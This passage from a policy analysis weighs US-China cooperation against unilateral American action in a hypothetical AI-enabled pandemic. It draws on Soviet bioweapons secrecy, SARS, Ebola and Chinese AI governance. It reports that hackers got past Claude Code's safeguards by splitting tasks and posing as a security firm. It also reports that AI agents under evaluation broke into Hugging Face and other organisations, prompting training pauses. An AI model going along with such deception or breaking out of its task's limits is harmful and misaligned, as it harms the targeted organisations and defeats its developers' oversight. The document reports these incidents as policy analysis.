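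Leitenberg's findings make parts of this account doubtful. He found no evidence of a long-range missile that could carry biological agents, and the weapons he did find evidence of could not have reached any part of the United States except Alaska. In The Moscow Times' *Vector Laboratory Probes the Secrets of Smallpox*, Netesov, a Russian scientist at Vector, dismisses reports of specially virulent strains as "fairy tales". Vector was a virus institute that had belonged to Biopreparat, so he had a reason to play the reports down. The Soviet Union very probably kept smallpox as a weapon while helping to eradicate the disease, but how much it kept is unclear.

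If Alibek is right about the strain from India, the Soviet Union exploited the eradication campaign directly. Even if he is wrong, it stood to gain from the campaign's success. As smallpox disappeared, countries stopped vaccinating against it, and the United States ended routine vaccination in 1972. Every year after that, more people had no immunity, which made a hidden stock of the virus more dangerous. Nothing suggests that Zhdanov proposed eradication for this purpose, and many Soviet health officials may not have known about the weapons. The health ministry could still cooperate sincerely while the military prepared to take advantage of the result.

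Secrecy about weapons may also have affected the campaign. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea, and the Soviet Union did not report it to the WHO. Zilinskas, who dates the outbreak to 1972, attributes it to an open-air weapons test on a nearby island. By his account, the wind carried the virus to a research ship, where it infected a scientist, who passed it to 11 other people, five of whom died. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s Al Zelicoff searches for clues to Soviet super smallpox strain* notes that historical documents do not describe such a test in 1971. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* suggests that settling the question will require learning what was happening on the island at the time.

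The United States made mistrust worse. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, but American agencies kept using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret programme continued. The White House's national security staff and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. After interviewing former Soviet officials, Leitenberg concluded that this deception did not cause Moscow's decision to violate the treaty. However, he and Zilinskas wrote, in a history quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), that a false belief about American production may have led to a massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. Both could be true if Moscow decided to cheat for its own reasons, then made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were cheating too.

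Scientists on both sides knew about this mistrust. Lev Sandakhchiev, who headed Vector, writes in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that each country suspected the other of misusing smallpox research for weapons even while their laboratories collaborated. The suspicion did not stop the vaccine deliveries, perhaps because WHO laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada could test the vaccine, so neither government had to trust the other's military to know that it worked.

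### How Moscow hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, which was believable because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. The KGB confiscated hospital records that might have contradicted this account, but two local pathologists secretly kept notes and tissue samples indicating that victims had inhaled the spores.

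Moscow maintained its account for more than a decade. In 1988 a group of Soviet physicians presented it to scientists in the United States and convinced some of them. The group included Pyotr Burgasov, whom Zilinskas names as a former deputy head of the Soviet programme for defence against biological weapons. In 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, acknowledged that the military was responsible. In 1994 an American-led team published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant on the same day.

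Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so no infected traveller brought the outbreak to the attention of a foreign hospital. Secrecy therefore did Moscow little harm, and the military moved production to Kazakhstan. Western governments got much of their information about the wider programme from a laboratory director who defected to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, according to Leitenberg. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed.

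### SARS and Beijing's reversal

SARS first appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. Under Chinese rules at the time, information about serious infectious diseases was a state secret until the health ministry announced it, and the authorities told the public little before 11 February 2003. Later that month a doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, where he infected guests who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

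On 3 April China's health minister said that Beijing had only 12 SARS cases and was safe to visit. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, knew that this was false. On 8 April Time magazine published his statement that a single military hospital had 60 SARS patients. Some Beijing hospitals hid patients during inspections by WHO experts.

The government changed course on 20 April. It dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's official count from 37 cases to 339. It also shortened the May holiday to reduce travel and built a hospital with about 1,000 beds in roughly a week. The WHO declared the worldwide outbreak contained on 5 July. SARS had infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774.

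Beijing reversed its policy after secrecy had stopped working. Other governments could count the infected people arriving from China and Hong Kong, and on 2 April the WHO had advised travellers to avoid Guangdong and Hong Kong. Each new false figure made officials less believable and threatened trade and tourism. China also had a new president, Hu Jintao, who could blame the cover-up on officials he dismissed. We can't tell how much each pressure mattered, but all were much stronger than anything Moscow had faced over Sverdlovsk. Beijing concealed the epidemic before 20 April, but there is little sign that it was exploiting the outbreak to gain an advantage over other countries.

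The outbreak also led to closer work with the United States. In October 2003 the two countries' health ministers agreed on a multi-year programme to strengthen public health in China, and a further agreement on emerging infectious diseases followed in 2005. Staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked in Beijing, helping to train Chinese disease investigators and improve influenza monitoring.

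China responded much faster when a new bird flu virus, H7N9, infected people in 2013. On 31 March, about six weeks after the first known patient fell ill, it reported the first cases to the WHO and published the virus's genetic sequences. It sent a sample of the virus to the American CDC in April. The reforms and contacts that followed SARS probably helped, but they did not guarantee openness. In August 2018, during a trade dispute between China and the United States, the New York Times reported that China had not supplied newer H7N9 samples to American laboratories for more than a year, despite repeated requests.

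### Ebola and the shrinking of the joint presence

The Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. The United States committed more than $2 billion and sent about 2,800 troops, mostly to Liberia, where they built treatment centres and helped set up laboratories. China gave about $120 million in aid and sent more than 1,000 medical workers. It opened a laboratory in Sierra Leone, and Chinese military medics ran a 100-bed treatment centre in the Liberian capital.

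American and Chinese laboratories both tested samples in Sierra Leone. In 2015 the two governments also agreed to help the African Union establish a disease control agency, the Africa CDC, which opened in 2017. Cooperation was relatively easy because the Ebola epidemic had not begun in either country, so neither had to defend itself against blame. Each could gain prestige by helping, and neither had to give up anything of military value. Many of their health officials also knew one another from the programmes that followed SARS.

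Those contacts had weakened by the start of 2020. Reuters reported that the American CDC's office in Beijing had shrunk from about 47 staff in January 2017 to about 14. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency left in July 2019, and nobody replaced her. China also tightened its rules on foreign access to human genetic material in 2019.

In February 2020 American officials objected to China's plan to build the Africa CDC's headquarters because they feared that Beijing would use the building to obtain health data. A larger American staff in Beijing might have heard about COVID-19 sooner, although the order that stopped Chinese laboratories from publishing would also have discouraged their scientists from speaking openly to American colleagues.

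### Which conditions would hold for an AI-made virus

The table compares four conditions that made cooperation easier. Its last column is a judgment about the scenario, in which nobody knows at first whose AI model helped make the virus.

| Condition | Smallpox | SARS | Ebola | AI-enabled pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could see what was happening | The vaccine, but not the weapons | Yes, once cases spread abroad | Yes | The disease, but not the AI work |
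| Secrecy was costly | Not for the weapons | Yes, by April 2003 | Neither country had much to hide | Depends on whose model it was |
| Working contacts already existed | Some, from polio | Some, and more afterwards | Yes | Fewer than in 2014 |
| What the states shared had low military value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Vaccines yes, advanced models no |

A pandemic virus would be hard to hide for long, because hospitals abroad would soon be treating patients with it. Its origin could be as hard to establish as that of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, because examining patients would not show foreign doctors what was in an AI developer's records. SARS suggests that a government withholding those records would be more likely to admit the truth once others could prove its account false. An insider such as Jiang could provide that proof, but investigators could not count on finding one.

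Contacts between China and the United States would be weaker than during the Ebola epidemic, although recent talks about AI may have created some new ones. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, and notes that the United States has withdrawn from the WHO and stood down several of its biosecurity institutions. Without American membership, the WHO would find it harder to serve as a neutral partner, as it did for smallpox. The workshop's participants saw China mainly as a competitor, but some also saw it as a possible collaborator on catastrophic risks.

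The biggest difference is probably military value. A dose of smallpox vaccine protected people but did not help anyone make a weapon, so each superpower could let the other give doses away freely. A general AI model that helps to design a vaccine may also help with weapons, cyberattacks and the development of the next model. Buchanan and colleagues report that defensive biological research is often hard to distinguish from weapons research, and that the Biological Weapons Convention has failed to resolve suspicions about its most powerful members. Neither government would readily let the other inspect its best AI laboratories.

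The two governments could more easily share virus samples, vaccines and records of a model's misuse. Independent laboratories could check the samples and vaccines, as they did for smallpox. But testing every batch of Soviet vaccine in the 1970s would have revealed nothing about the weapons plants. Similarly, large Chinese vaccine donations during an AI-enabled pandemic would be good evidence that Beijing was helping to fight the disease, but would reveal almost nothing about what it was doing in its data centres.

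## How China has responded to AI dangers since 2023

Since 2023, Chinese officials have described AI as a danger to all countries, and several official documents list biological weapons among its possible misuses. Most of these documents place no legal duty on the companies that build the models. Over the same period, American officials and companies have accused Chinese groups of spying with AI and of copying American models. When two American developers paused some of their training in 2026, Chinese companies seem to have carried on as planned. There is no public sign that Beijing tried to take advantage of the pauses, but they were too short and too narrow to offer much advantage.

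### Official talks up to 2024

In November 2023, China, the United States and more than two dozen other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories said they were especially concerned about the dangers of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Chinese and American officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no major agreement and mainly established that the two sides could talk.

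Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was a sentence in two official summaries, with no means of verification. It required little of either side, because neither had announced any plan to let a machine make that decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University still considers it a clear red line. In his chapter of the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he suggests that Beijing and Washington persuade other nuclear powers to adopt it. He adds that verification problems and a lack of trust will make a more detailed agreement difficult.

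After Geneva, the two governments held no official dialogue on AI for more than two years, while AI models improved greatly.

### Rules and promises about biological misuse

China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so a laboratory can train a very capable model without being subject to them.

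The Biosecurity Law of 2021 prohibits anyone from developing biological weapons, with or without AI, but doesn't specifically require AI developers to prevent this. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Officials can base stricter rules on the amendment, but it doesn't itself specify what companies must test.

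Biological misuse appears mostly in documents with less legal force. In February 2024 a national standards committee published security requirements that regulators use to assess AI services. The committee told providers to pay attention to the risk that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but most of its detailed tests concern matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy.

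The same committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, which recommends that developers keep sensitive data about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of training. In a second version a year later, the committee warned that extremists could use AI to learn how to make and use such weapons, and that existing controls might then stop working. A similar fear motivated the American exercises. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it doesn't necessarily break the law.

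In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had already promised alongside Western companies at a summit in Seoul to publish a plan for handling severe risks by February 2025, but it missed that deadline.

The most detailed Chinese work on biological misuse comes from researchers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with two thresholds for each kind of danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, while one that crosses the "red line" should not be deployed or developed further until its makers have dealt with the problem. The laboratory tested leading Chinese and American models and found none over a red line, but it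 couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

It is harder to tell how much these promises change what companies do. In February 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said DeepSeek's model was the worst his company had tested at refusing to give dangerous biological information. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments less than two months earlier. Amodei runs a competitor and favours tighter controls on China, so his account needs independent confirmation. However, he also said he didn't think the model was dangerous yet.

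### Unofficial dialogues and Chinese suspicions

While official talks were suspended, scholars kept meeting. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security since October 2019, according to Xiao and colleagues. In another series of meetings in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines. One was that no AI system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction or violate the convention against biological weapons.

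In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, proposed that official talks between the two governments start with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups (Xiao, 2026). She named biological misuse as one of two logical starting points. She reasons that neither country benefits when a small group gains abilities that only state laboratories once had. She also criticises Beijing for failing to say publicly what it wants from the talks, which has left Washington to set much of the agenda.

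Scholars who attend such meetings probably favour cooperation more than Chinese officials in general do. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which collects official statements, has the same selection problem. MIRI is an American institute that wants governments to stop the race towards superhuman AI. That would need China's agreement, so the institute has a reason to look for encouraging quotations.

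Other Chinese commentators expect the United States to use safety as a pretext for gaining an advantage. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, some argued that Washington wanted talks on AI because it feared that China was winning, and predicted that it would tighten its controls anyway. Both governments say that AI could endanger everyone, but some commentators in each country think the other government says so mainly to slow its rival down.

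### Hacking, distillation and stolen secrets

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They split the attack into small tasks and told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

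Beijing rejected the accusation and said it opposes hacking. Some independent security specialists criticised Anthropic for publishing too little technical evidence for others to check who was responsible. Anthropic could see how the hackers used its model, so its description of the method is probably reliable. Its claim that the Chinese state was responsible is harder for outsiders to assess.

The campaign took place in 2025, an ordinary year. If Chinese intelligence was already using American AI to break into companies then, the same activity during a pandemic would continue existing hostile conduct. It would count as exploiting the pandemic if the hackers changed their targets or methods to suit the crisis, as American prosecutors allege Chinese hackers did in 2020 by targeting COVID-19 research.

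Accusations of distillation are more frequent, and concern companies rather than spies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If this is accurate, a Chinese company could exploit a weakness in American defences within a day, without waiting for instructions from Beijing. Anthropic also warned that copied models might lack the safeguards that stop people from using the originals to develop biological weapons.

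In September, three American agencies, including the FBI, made a similar accusation in an advisory about "aggressive, malicious" distillation by Chinese developers. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Developers do routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but that doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

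Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files on the company's AI systems while secretly working with two Chinese companies. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to a year in prison, and prosecutors are appealing against the dismissal, according to Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

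In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor that it said had funded him. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that MiraclePlus denies investing in the company. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the country's progress in AI did not come from stolen secrets. The case is good evidence that a person with Chinese business interests stole American AI technology, but so far the court has not accepted that he did it for the Chinese state.

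### The American pauses of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during evaluations. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI halted further work on its most capable models. This was the first time Chinese developers could see their strongest competitors slow down because of a danger AI had caused.

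Xi spoke at an AI conference in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, and said that AI must always stay under human control, Xiao reports. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, so the speech shows what Beijing wanted to say about AI safety before it could cite an American failure.

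An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai also helped to contain the attack. Xiao presents this as a sign of the value of international cooperation, but the model was already public, so the defenders did not need Z.ai or the Chinese government to decide to help.

Chinese developers made no obvious attempt to use the pauses. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before OpenAI announced its pause, so the release continued work already under way. Xiao's examples of growing concern about safety in China include public remarks by the head of DeepSeek and a co-founder of Z.ai, but no pause in training. She would have had good reason to mention it if a leading Chinese company had suspended its work in sympathy.

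China became warier of American AI. A government database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba responded by banning employees from using the model at work. Meanwhile, American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models. These steps could all be sincere precautions, but they also help domestic developers at the expense of foreign competitors.

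The sharpest exchange followed Amodei's 12 September essay. He argued for a global slowdown that would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. China's foreign ministry accused him of "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together. In the reply that KPBS quotes, the ministry's spokesman did not say whether China would slow down. The state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. From Beijing's point of view, Amodei was asking China to slow down and also accept a permanent disadvantage.

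Chinese security officials expressed both concern about AI and distrust of the United States. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, wanted a system for preventing and managing AI security risks in place sooner. Apparently in the same article, he accused "certain nations" of using their lead in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

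Any effect of the pauses on the AI gap would be hard to detect. If every American developer had stopped completely for two weeks while China continued at full pace, the gap would have closed by half a month. In fact, only some training at two companies stopped. The measured gap can vary by months from one test to another, so an effect of that size would not show up. Chinese companies were also already on course to double their AI spending in 2026, so heavy spending in the third quarter would not depart from the trend.

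The choice of test explains the sharp narrowing of the gap on the LiveBench ranking by October at least as well as the pauses do, because the same DeepSeek model trailed far behind on an index that relies more on private questions. OpenAI's September pause was broader than the one in August, and any benefit to China from it might not appear until Chinese companies release their next generation of models.

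### The September agreement and what followed

Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart official AI talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that trade negotiators He Lifeng and Scott Bessent discussed AI in New York on 20 September. Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

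*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' texts side by side. The texts are almost identical in substance, but the governments' accounts of the discussions around the agreement, and of the leaders' next meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. The table draws on those texts and on Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

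| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China respects the American wording |
| Purpose of talks in September | Trump said both sides wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" | Xi said both countries should manage AI and keep it under human control |
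| Result of the Shenzhen meeting | No major military action without a human involved | Both should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control |

The difference over purpose matters more than the dispute over the name. Trump opposes new limits on AI, and he claimed that China did too. But Xi's public statements suggest that he wants more management of AI, preferably through international bodies. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that on 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with the American dialogue as one of several others. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump told leaders at the Shenzhen summit that the United States would not allow "any form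 of globalist regulation".

Bessent described the dialogue most fully in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to have a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Talks about testing could help guard against biological misuse, because testers in both countries need to know whether a model can help someone make a virus. The talks are also sensitive, because a good test of that ability shows what a model can do.

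Progress since then has been modest. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that officials had not settled the details of the incident channel nearly eight weeks after the September announcement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on basic safety measures, but not what they would require. News reports of the Shenzhen meeting do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place or whether the leaders' conversation counted as one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

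Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. In September, Xiao had asked both governments to avoid such steps just before a dialogue. The rule followed the scandal at Nvidia, so it is weak evidence of a plan to exploit the talks, but it proved right the Chinese commentators who had predicted tighter controls. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

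Bessent sees no contradiction between talking to China and competing with it. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said after the meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The dialogue has not yet faced a crisis, but it survived the new restrictions, which suggests that both governments want it to continue even while they compete.

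### How far this carries over to a pandemic

China's restraint in the summer of 2026 should change our expectations only slightly. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that Beijing is inclined to exploit an AI crisis. Suppose also that an opportunistic government had a 20% chance of doing something visible during those short pauses, and that any other government had a 5% chance of doing something that looked similar. Having seen nothing, we should lower our estimate to about 46%. These inputs are guesses, but any plausible numbers would give a small change, because even an opportunistic government had little to gain.

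China could also easily treat the incidents as another country's problem. They killed nobody, the agents were American, and OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged what had happened. A pandemic would kill Chinese citizens too, and it might take weeks or months to learn whose model had helped make the virus. Fear could make Beijing more willing to restrain its own companies, as it restrained much of its economy during COVID-19. It could also make officials more secretive if they suspected the model was Chinese.

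The evidence that Chinese developers would keep training applies more directly to a pandemic. When American companies stopped training, Chinese developers had no legal obligation to stop and many reasons to continue. They would probably also continue during a pandemic unless Beijing ordered them to stop. The government could quickly give such an order, but its actions in 2026 don't show what would persuade it to.

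The incident channel would help only if officials used it. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel would also be harder to use in a pandemic because neither government has said publicly what counts as an AI incident. The first sign of an AI-made virus would be sick people, and health officials might spend weeks studying the disease before anyone suspected that AI was involved. An outbreak of unknown origin should probably count as an AI incident from the start.

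If someone linked a pandemic to an AI model, the dispute over Anthropic's spying report suggests what might follow. An American developer might say its records pointed to a user in China, and Beijing would deny it, as it denied Anthropic's claim in 2025. If a Chinese developer held the records, Washington would have to decide whether to believe a company that answers to the Chinese state. Publishing the records could show others how to make the virus. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on which scientists, from both countries or from neither, could examine the records in confidence.

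## The case for the United States acting alone

An agreement on who could examine an AI developer's records would help only if both governments kept to it during the pandemic. Supporters of unilateral action have reason to doubt that Beijing would. Their case draws on writers who were discussing AI races, biotechnology or crisis planning in general, not Chinese AI development during an AI-enabled pandemic. Put as strongly as possible, it has four premises:

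1. China would gain AI capability relative to the United States during the pandemic.
2. The gain would be lasting and dangerous.
3. Consulting allies or Beijing before acting would take too long or reveal American plans.
4. The United States has measures that would work without their agreement.

If all four are true, Washington should take those measures immediately and consult others afterwards. This also assumes that the measures would prevent more harm than they cause, which is much more plausible for some measures than for others.

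### Whether China would gain AI capability

This premise is easiest to defend without accusing China of anything, because China would gain ground by continuing to develop AI while American companies paused. Writers who distrust the Chinese government give reasons to think it would also seek a larger gain.

The *2024 Report to Congress* by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, says China is massively subsidizing AI and other sectors to achieve global dominance. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which also warns that probably nobody could dissuade Xi Jinping if he decided to risk a catastrophic conflict.

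Sobolik (2025), in the Hudson Institute memo *Pathogen as Policy*, expects China to use biotechnology for hostile purposes. He suggests that China could engineer a virus that spares its own people, or develop a vaccine in advance and withhold it from the population it targeted. His evidence is stronger for Chinese interest in such weapons than for a plan to use them. Scholars at a Chinese military university have written about genetic weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Such a weapon would have to exploit a genetic difference that nearly everyone in one group has and few others share, and such differences are rare. Sobolik also describes the alleged smuggling of a crop fungus by two Chinese nationals as attempted agroterrorism, although the charges he lists are conspiracy, false statements, visa fraud and smuggling.

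One of his examples comes closer to the scenario. During COVID-19, a Chinese state centre chose the company Synthgene for a project to use AI to get around Western patents on vaccine technology, with a military laboratory as a partner. The project is evidence that China sought a commercial advantage from AI during a pandemic, but a 2016 national plan had already called for an internationally competitive vaccine industry. Designing around patents is also common in the drug industry, and more vaccine manufacturers might have helped other countries.

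China's wider record is mixed. During COVID-19 it mostly carried on with earlier plans, and it made no visible attempt to exploit the American pauses of 2026. Supporters of unilateral action can reply that AI was worth much less in 2020 and that the pauses were short, so neither case tested what Beijing would do with a real opportunity. This is a fair explanation of why there is little evidence of exploitation, but it doesn't show that China would exploit a pandemic.

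Critics can also object that the premise treats China as exploiting the pandemic when it is only continuing its AI work. Supporters can answer that the American lead shrinks either way, which is true, but if an American pause is the cause, Washington can make the pause narrower. Suppose it restricted only what models can do in biology, and this slowed American AI progress by 10% for three months while China continued at full pace. The lead would shrink by 0.3 months, or about nine days, compared with three months if all American development stopped.

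Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* disputes the idea that Beijing is racing towards AGI. China's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt. Transformer also cites a report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI "Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, so China could gain ground without an order from the state.

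Expecting a race may also help cause one. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. During a pandemic, the same people might be arguing in Beijing for a pause while Washington announced measures against Chinese AI.

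Supporters of unilateral action can reply that China was subsidising its AI industry long before this plan, and that Beijing might treat American restraint as an opportunity. Washington can still act despite the security dilemma, but the dilemma is a reason to prefer measures that protect American systems over ones that threaten Chinese ones.

### Whether the gain would be lasting and dangerous

According to Transformer, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, many people in American policy circles came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance over everyone else. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world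 was at stake.

A similar fear underlies *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja summarise it as arguing that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

A lead might become so valuable because AI can speed up AI research. Suppose that research doubles in speed once a country's models reach a certain level, and that one country reaches that level three months before the other. By the time the second country gets there, the leader has done work that would have taken six months at the old speed. The second country can now do the same work in three months, so the gap in capability has grown, but the second country is still three months behind. To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to use that time to hold its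 rival back, for example by disabling its data centres, or have a lasting advantage in something else that research requires, such as chips, where the United States is currently ahead.

China would also have to overtake the United States first. It currently trails by three to nine months, so even at full pace it would catch up only if American development stopped completely for that long. Overtaking is therefore most plausible if the true gap is near three months and the American pause is long and broad. Even if the United States kept its lead, a narrower gap could be dangerous because the U.S. government would have less time to prepare for Chinese models as capable as the best American ones.

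Washington may also be unable to tell whether a lead would last. Predd and colleagues report that participants in the Two Moonshots exercises wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Without that ability, officials in a pandemic would have to rely on their general beliefs about AI. Supporters of unilateral action can argue that even a small chance of permanent Chinese dominance justifies acting. But a small chance of war between nuclear powers deserves the same weight, so this argument gives little support to measures that might start one.

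Some people who hold this premise benefit when others believe it. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Scale AI, which Wang led, won a $249 million contract from the Defense Department in 2022. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain, though they don't show that either man is wrong. Transformer has less obvious reason to be biased, since its main funder also supported several organisations that shaped the American policy it criticises.

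### Whether there would be time to consult

Secrecy and speed matter most for measures that others can undermine if they learn of them in advance. If Washington spent a month negotiating new limits on chip sales, Chinese companies could use that time to buy more chips. But the United States wouldn't need secrecy to test travellers for the virus or use American computers to design a vaccine.

Sobolik argues that Washington can't rely on the WHO for timely information about health threats. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission complains that countries have responded to Chinese trade practices largely without coordinating. This supports the claim that consultation is slow, but not that Washington should skip it, since the Commission concludes that the United States should build a coalition of like-minded countries. Neither source shows that allies would leak American plans,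 and officials would have to judge that risk case by case.

Preparation could also reduce the delay. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Chorev and Predd (2025), lists an AI-engineered pandemic among the catastrophes people fear. Chorev and Predd want national security leaders to plan for AI crises now, because past governments had to improvise when events upset their strategies. They don't predict that China would exploit a pandemic. If officials had worked out their options beforehand, consultation would take less time, and this premise would be weaker.

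Acting quickly is also risky when nobody knows who made the virus. Suppose that American officials suspect China of releasing it and are considering sabotaging a Chinese data centre. If they are right, sabotage prevents a harm of 10. If they are wrong, it starts a military conflict that does a harm of 100. If p is the probability that they are right, sabotage is worthwhile only when

10p > 100(1 − p),

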